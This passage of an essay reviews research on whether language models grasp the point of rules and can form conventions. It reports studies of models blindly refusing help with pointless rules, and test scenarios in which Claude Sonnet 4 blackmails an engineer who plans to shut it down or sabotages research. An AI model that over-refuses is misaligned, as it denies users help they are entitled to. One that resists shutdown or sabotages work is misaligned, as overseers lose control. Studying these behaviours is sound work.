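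Pattison and colleagues take this to show that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. The 42.6% is an upper limit on how often that happened, because a response counted as engaging even if it considered whether the rule should be obeyed and decided that it should. Human reviewers also found that GPT-5.4 was too quick to classify responses as engaging. Its judgments that a response didn't engage were much more reliable, so there is better evidence that about a third of responses refused without addressing that question. We can't tell whether the model missed the point in those cases or just didn't mention it.

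A model may also have had some other reason to refuse. Lazar writes in the essay that his group made sure the cases involved no prospect of harm, but this doesn't fit the paper, which allowed requests about picking locks and jamming signals. A model also has only the user's account. Anyone who wants to get round a good rule can say that it is a bad one, so a developer might defend a cautious model on Schauer's grounds, that a poor judge of exceptions does better by sticking to the rule. That defence is reasonable when the user wants to pick a lock, but weak when he wants to stop sorting rubbish that all goes to the same landfill.

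Extended reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4, which helped in 9.7% of the defeated-rule cases with it and 9.9% without it. Lazar attributes models' failure to help to the final stages of training. He thinks that when developers teach a model to obey the rules that apply to the model itself, it also learns to enforce other people's rules on its users. The large differences between companies fit this explanation, but the companies' models differ in many other ways, and the study didn't vary the training.

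### Do models reason better than most people?

Although his group found so much blind refusal, Lazar thinks the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He means analytical competence, and his evidence comes mainly from written cases.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) was the first test by Lazar's group. Models and people each analyzed twelve cases, identifying the morally relevant facts, linking them to reasons and arguing for a conclusion. Judges who didn't know who had written each analysis rated the models' work at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models did worse relative to the people. Lazar says a later test with 1,000 cases didn't reproduce this weakness. Capable models identified much the same relevant facts with or without the added detail, though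 a very small model was distracted by it. He concedes the test may be too easy to show differences between the good models.

For a test called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and the best models' answers met only about 60–70% of them by weight. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that nobody knew what a good human score would be, because the philosophers had written criteria, not answers. They asked the models to write criteria too, and these scored as high as 89% against the experts'. Models' scores on the original task also rose when Zhu and Lazar removed ambiguities from the experts' wording. These results are good evidence that models know what a philosopher would look for in an answer, but weaker evidence that they would judge well themselves, since a student can learn to write an excellent marking scheme just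 by reading enough of them.

Others share Lazar's opinion. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that models' moral reasoning is "way better" than an average human's. In an experiment reported in The Decoder, Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o above a human expert's. The model used more moral and positive language than the expert, which may explain part of its advantage. Lazar is wary of such ratings because length and style sway people.

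His group's own work also provides some evidence against the claim, or at least limits it. In "Incoherent Values?", the researchers built 100 ladders of seven statements, each describing more of some good thing than the one before. A ladder might start with saving one life and end with saving a thousand. Models then had to choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model without the later stages of training scored 10%. Lazar had expected better. There is no human score here either, so the result doesn't show whether models are less coherent than people.

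A written case also spares the reader much of the effort of noticing what matters, because its author has already decided what to mention. In a real bakery, nobody points out that the woman stepping back into line was there before. Lazar makes this point too, and his group has started to test models on 190 clips of first-person video, but it has no human results to compare them with. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that the tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgements on tidy scenarios. The claim about the median human is therefore plausible for explaining written cases, but there is little evidence either way about noticing what matters in a shop.

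### Training on reasons

If models often know the reasons for rules but don't act on them, including reasons in the training that shapes their behaviour might help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional situations in which a model working on its own has a tempting but unethical option, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three situations.

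Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining a similar temptation. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also declined but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct | 15% |
| Examples of good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 3% |

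The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so its conduct can't explain the difference. Results were similar when the researchers made the sets equal in size. They also tried a set of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These had little in common with the test, but they worked as well as a set of imitation tests 28 times as large. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

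This experiment compares examples with and without reasons, rather than a bare rule with the same rule explained, and the examples with reasoning may have been better written in other ways. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers could teach two copies of a model the same pool rule, tell only one of them what the rule was for, and then test both on a day with no art class. The cases in *Teaching Claude Why* also call for the model to keep to a moral rule under pressure, so they don't show that it would stop following one when the reason for it lapses.

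The instruction that produced the best examples told the assistant to object to a rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. A model that learnt this would criticise a bad rule and still comply with it, which resembles the most common pattern in *Blind Refusal*. A developer may want this deference from an assistant with access to a company's email. It makes less sense when a tenant asks for help with an absurd rule, because the human has already decided.

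Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits, using documents that described the traits and conversations that displayed them. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was vague. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model began to ask for clarification about "What is 1+1?". The team concluded that too many examples of the form "if X, then do Y" teach a model to do Y all the time.

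There is a serious risk that a machine will apply a convention everywhere when it should depend on circumstances. A robot trained on thousands of shops where people queue, and on hardly any bars, might learn to queue everywhere. The team's most successful document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to act on them, but the team didn't test whether these explanations were why it succeeded.

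Developers also write long documents on how their models should behave, and they measure how well the models comply. OpenAI reports that compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Blind Refusal*, GPT-5.4 Thinking helped in fewer than one in ten of the cases where the rule was defeated. The two tests measure different things, but they suggest that a model can follow its developer's rules well and still respond poorly when the reason for someone else's rule no longer applies.

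### Telling competence from imitation

A model could judge a queue-jumper correctly and explain the verdict well by continuing familiar text, and the explanation might have nothing to do with the verdict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) starts from the finding that models' explanations often don't match their decisions. It has a model state the general rule by which it refuses requests, checks whether that rule predicts its actual refusals, and trains the model until the two agree. The training can change either the explanation or the behaviour to fit the other, and both approaches worked.

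This makes explanations more informative, but a consistent model can still be unwise. For example, it could truthfully say that it refuses to help with any rule-breaking. To find out whether a model follows the *point* of a rule, researchers have to change the point and keep everything else the same. In the summer camp example, they could add a boy who shouts as he jumps but barely makes a splash.

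| | The ban protects the art from splashes | The ban keeps the art tent quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **The girl splashes silently** | The reason applies | The reason lapses |
| **The boy shouts but doesn't splash** | The reason lapses | The reason applies |

A model that ignores the stated reason gives the same answer to both cases in each row. It gets half of the individual cases right, which may look like partial understanding, but it never gets both cases in the same row right. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. So researchers should score each row as a pair. The controls in *Blind Refusal* are separate stories rather than pairs of this kind, so they may differ from the other stories in more than the quality of the rule.

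The opposite check is to change something that shouldn't matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of their situations when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The AI's name has no bearing on whether it should sabotage research, so the model's better conduct must have depended partly on something other than the reasons against sabotage. Similarly, someone who understands queues will give the same verdict when a story about one is reworded, but when InstructGPT judged the stories about bathroom queues in 2022, the similarity of its verdicts correlated strongly with the similarity of the stories' wording (0.90).

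Researchers can also look inside the model. Pattison and colleagues cite work by Zhao and others, who found that models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. If models also have an internal signal for whether a rule should still be followed, researchers could look for it in the third of responses that contained a refusal but no discussion of that question. Finding it would suggest that the model had detected the issue but left it out of its response. Researchers would then have to alter the signal and see whether the response changed, because a network can carry information it never uses.

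A model that passed all three checks could still have learnt everything it knows by imitating people, as children largely do. But imitation would no longer be a reason to doubt that it tracks the purpose of the rule, at least in the kinds of case tested. Passing would not show whether the model would act on that purpose, because the pool test only requires a verdict. A robot at the baker's would have to notice the fire alarm while it was busy buying bread, and leave the queue without anyone prompting it to think about what queues are for.

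## Whether artificial agents can form and keep conventions together

A robot that leaves the bakery when the fire alarm goes off is responding to a convention that people made. Artificial agents now also deal with each other, and researchers have studied whether groups of them can settle on conventions without being told which to follow. The agents in a group might only act alike, or they might also expect each other to do so, or even hold each other to account.

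### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five turns and is instructed to collect as many points as it can. The instructions don't mention a group, and the agents get no reward for agreeing as a group.

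Groups of agents all running the same model settled on a single letter by round 15 when that model was Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each round had as many pairings as agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had played about 30 times by then. Groups running Llama 2, an older model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

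A version with only two letters, Q and M, is easier to follow. On its first turn, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. After a match it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a first mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. Suppose that four such agents happen to begin like this:

| Turn | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Pairs | Result |
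|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | M | Q | M | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | All lose 50 |
| 2 | M | Q | M | Q | 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | All lose 50 |
| 3 | M | M | M | M | Any | All gain 100 |

By the third turn, every agent has failed twice and has both played and seen each letter once, but in different orders. Agents 2 and 4 saw M last, and an agent with that history chooses M 84.8% of the time. Agents 1 and 3 saw Q last, but an agent with that history chooses Q only 45.1% of the time. The chance that all four choose M is therefore 0.549² × 0.848², or about 22%, compared with 0.451² × 0.152², or about 0.5%, for Q. Once they match, they tend to stay with that letter.

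Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because the group favours one letter even though its members show no preference on their first turn. They found such a bias in all four models. The name is slightly misleading, since the asymmetry is in how each agent responds to its history, and they found it by giving a single agent different histories. But a developer who tested only the agent's first choice would have missed this asymmetry.

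### How easily agents give up a convention

Once a group had agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues added a "committed minority" of agents that always used the other letter. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The lower figure comes from Llama 3 in groups of 48, so a single agent could be enough. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter even without a committed minority.

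These groups lost little by switching to the other letter, since it worked just as well. A queue would be much less useful if one stubborn customer could end it, because people who had already waited would lose their place.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the two-word game with four models, three of them new to the research. They recorded how each model responded to every possible memory and used these records to simulate much larger groups. The agents now chose between words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between those two words, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Sometimes a group reversed its members' individual preference. A lone Llama agent preferred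 "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs ended with "African" in the smallest groups shown and 100% in the largest. Most groups reached agreement, but large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

### Did the models already know the game?

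Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement was spontaneous. They point out that after a match, the program narrows an agent's options to the matching word, which makes another match more likely. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. They gave the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the word as the best move after a match. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

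In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the narrowing treats all words alike, so it can't explain why groups prefer some of them. They also asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If agents had kept the first word that worked, as the models recommend, different pairs would have stuck to different words and the group would never have agreed. A model reciting a known outcome also wouldn't give way to a committed minority.

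This is a good answer to the charge of recitation, but it makes it harder to say that the agents share a convention in Lewis's sense, which requires almost everyone to expect almost everyone else to conform. Each agent correctly expects its partner to say M, but it doesn't know that there is a group. The agents act alike, but their expectations only partly meet Lewis's requirement.

The agents aren't typical mere conformers either, because their instructions state the payoffs. A shopper who queues from habit sees other people queuing without knowing why they do it. These agents know the reason to match, though they don't know they are part of a larger group. The naming game therefore doesn't test whether agents can share a convention without knowing its justification.

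*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) comes closer to such a test by removing the rewards. In a group of 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three labels, one label came to dominate even though the agents could learn only from each other's choices. This shows that a common pattern can form without any reason for it. Such a pattern may also be fragile in large groups. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a finding by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia that models agree on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which varies by model.

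City St George's, the university of two of the original researchers, announced the naming-game result under the headline *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*. "Norms" is too strong a word. By Malle and colleagues' definition, people must demand that others follow a norm, and no agent in the game demanded anything. When an agent said Q instead of M, its partner lost 50 points and could respond only by choosing a different letter next time.

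### Groups of people and models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and language models in the same groups. In each of 40 rounds, participants in random pairs described the same abstract shape. Each then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity of everyone's final descriptions.

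| Share of agents in the group | Consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | About 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 0.534 | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | About 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 | About 4% higher |

A few agents helped people agree, apparently by adapting to them, though only three agents took part in that condition. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, neither side adapted fully to the other. At 75%, the group agreed again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. With few agents, 80% of the final descriptions compared the shape to a living thing or an object, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75% agents, only 5% did, and most descriptions listed triangles and squares.

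The agents had this influence partly because they all came from the same model, so their descriptions were alike from the start, and partly because they changed less than people did. People at first resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but gradually adopted them as they became more common. The disruption isn't inevitable, since consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725 when Chen and colleagues repeated the 33.3% condition with a smaller model.

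People and machines can therefore come to share a way of speaking, but high agreement doesn't show whether it came from the people or the machines. If robots from one maker all had the same odd idea of what counts as joining a queue, customers might adopt it. Seo and Thorson's worry that machines could take over a community's practices now has some experimental support, at least for words. But the participants had no moral reason to prefer one description of a shape over another, so only habit and taste gave them reason to resist.

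### Agents that learn to punish

Earlier experiments at DeepMind gave agents a way to punish each other. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, used small neural networks that learnt by trial and error and had no knowledge of language. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and ate berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when each new berry became worth only 1 point to the agent that had eaten it. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one was poisonous.

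Agents could also fire a beam that cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rule, nothing happened when an agent ate the poisonous berry except the delayed poisoning.
- With the useful rule, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever hit a marked agent with the beam made a net gain of 15 points.
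- With the useful rule and a pointless one, agents also became marked if they ate a certain harmless berry.

The payoffs explain why agents had to learn to punish before they learnt to obey. If other agents punish a forbidden meal with probability *p*, eating a harmless forbidden berry is worth 4 − 35*p* points on average. An agent loses points by eating it only if *p* is above 4/35, or about 11%. Early in training, the agents aimed badly and often hit innocent targets, so breaking the rule added little risk.

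Agents without a rule never learnt to avoid the poison. Agents with the useful rule did, and those that also had the pointless rule avoided it even better throughout training. Groups with both rules had more points in total only in the middle stages, because each justified punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. Unlike groups with both rules, groups with only the useful rule sometimes went back to punishing innocent agents.

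Köster and colleagues explain the result in their later article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). An agent that has learnt to spot a marked agent and hit it can use that skill to enforce any rule, but learning to avoid one colour of berry doesn't help it avoid another. The pointless rule gave the agents more practice at enforcing, which made the useful rule more effective. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had shown in a formal model that pointless rules can make groups more robust, because they let members see more often whether the group still enforces its rules.

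These experiments support Ferreira's claim that people can benefit from a rule without knowing the reason for it. Köster and colleagues compare the agents to communities in Latin America that add ash when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal, but the cooks usually say only that it is their tradition. The agents likewise couldn't tell which of their two rules mattered. They were protected only because the researchers knew which berry was poisonous and wrote the rule accordingly. If the poison had moved to berries of another colour, the agents would have kept enforcing the old rule.

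Other researchers have let the rules evolve. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, a program searched for norms that helped a group of learning agents divide up its work. Repeated runs arrived at similar norms when the program favoured simple ones, and at varied norms when it did not. The researchers did not have to write each rule, but they still chose the group's welfare as the goal of the search.

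### Is punishment the same as accountability?

Agents that punish each other's violations have, in Gilbert's terms, no joint commitment that would give one of them the standing to rebuke another, even though they seem to reach the highest degree of sharing. When a woman in a queue calls back a man who has pushed in, she is claiming something he owes her. The berry agents fire because they earn 15 points. If the researchers had marked innocent agents, the others would presumably have punished them just as readily. A marked agent can't see its own mark, so it can't recognise that it has done wrong or dispute the charge.

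One might reply that human enforcement is often no better. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that much of it rests on very simple processes. People like what is familiar and feel uncomfortable with the unexpected, so they are less friendly to someone who breaks a norm. A customer who glares at a queue-jumper may be reacting this way, without thinking about what he owes her.

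Heyes distinguishes complying with a norm and enforcing it from *commentary*, or talking about what people should do. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* questions how much of this is necessary for having norms. Female fruit flies copy each other's preference for males of a certain colour, which can create local traditions, so learning to conform seems insufficient. Commentary also varies in strength. "I do not like your behavior" reports a feeling, but "Your behavior is inappropriate" appeals to a standard that the other person can dispute. The customer who glares could say why the man is in the wrong, while the berry agents have no way to make or answer such a claim. Language models can make and answer these claims, but the naming game gave them no opportunity to do so.

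### The theory of appropriateness

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose an account of norms that covers both people and machines. Following Ruth Millikan, they define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large group of strangers.

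On this account, people queue at the baker's because others have queued there before. Queueing is also a norm because people generally disapprove of anyone who pushes in, and they learnt to disapprove from precedent too. The theory therefore allows a norm to survive even when few people follow it, as with Gilbert's thank-you notes, as long as people still reproach each other in the usual way.

Leibo and colleagues also suggest that people decide what to do much as a language model produces text, by continuing the pattern of what came before. They think this explains why standards of behaviour depend on context, are often arbitrary, work automatically and change over time. Norms can be *explicit*, such as laws and proverbs, or *implicit*, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can follow and enforce implicit norms without being able to state them precisely.

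If the theory is right, people and machines can share a convention without knowing why it holds. An agent needs to recognise the situation, continue the pattern and respond to approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues think language models already have much of the common sense this requires. For example, engineers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not stray phones. A robot based on a language model can instead be told to behave like a human janitor. They add that whether a machine belongs to a community depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member, so testing the machine alone cannot settle the question.

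Precedent can be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* isn't about this theory, but it warns that machines trained on old material, such as children's stories from ten or twenty years ago, may perpetuate obsolete norms. Leibo and colleagues could answer that a machine should also learn from the reactions it gets now. That would help if a robot's customers objected when it followed an old custom, but not if most of them were also robots trained on the same stories.

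A defender of the most demanding view will object that the theory of appropriateness explains how norms persist but not why anyone ought to follow them. Foot-binding, for example, had both precedent and sanctions behind it. Leibo and colleagues accept that sanctions can stabilise bad behaviour, and they aim to explain how people who disagree manage to live together, not to justify each norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm to avoid punishment from endorsing it, which means finding compliance rewarding in itself. It adds that people usually follow social norms only if others do, but often treat moral norms as unconditional. The theory therefore makes it plausible that a machine could share a convention without understanding it, but not that such a machine could tell which conventions are worth keeping.

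### What an experiment on a moral convention would add

In the naming game, every letter is as good as any other, but a moral convention needs a principle that rules out some options and leaves at least two open. Researchers could give a group of agents the four options from Ferreira's new shop: forming a line, taking tickets, serving men first, and serving whoever tips most. Once the group settled on forming a line, the researchers could add a committed minority that insisted on one of the other options.

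| | Minority insists on tickets | Minority insists on serving men first |
|---|---|---|
| **The agents only match each other** | The group switches once the minority is large enough | The group switches at about the same size |
| **The agents hold to a principle of fairness** | The group switches once the minority is large enough | The group resists, or needs a much larger minority |

Groups gave up M less readily than Q for no good reason, so the researchers would also have to repeat the test with meaningless labels for the same options. Otherwise a preference for certain words could look like a principle.

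Some agents would also have to lose by conforming, as the person at the back of a queue does. In the naming game everyone gains from a match, so following the convention is always in an agent's own interest. Agents would need to be able to complain in words and answer complaints, without earning points for complaining. If they stopped objecting as soon as such a reward was removed, they had been objecting only to earn it. The researchers could plant false complaints to see whether agents gave way to anyone who protested or checked who had arrived first.

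To test whether understanding matters, researchers would teach some groups only what to do and teach others the reasons as well. If Ferreira's account is right, both sets would do equally well in cases the convention covered, but the groups that had not learned the reasons would do worse when something new happened, such as the first order by telephone. Finally, some of the customers should be people, because agents can complain to each other without any person accepting that an agent is entitled to its turn. Only a mixed queue would show whether someone who pushed in front of a robot would apologise to it and move back.
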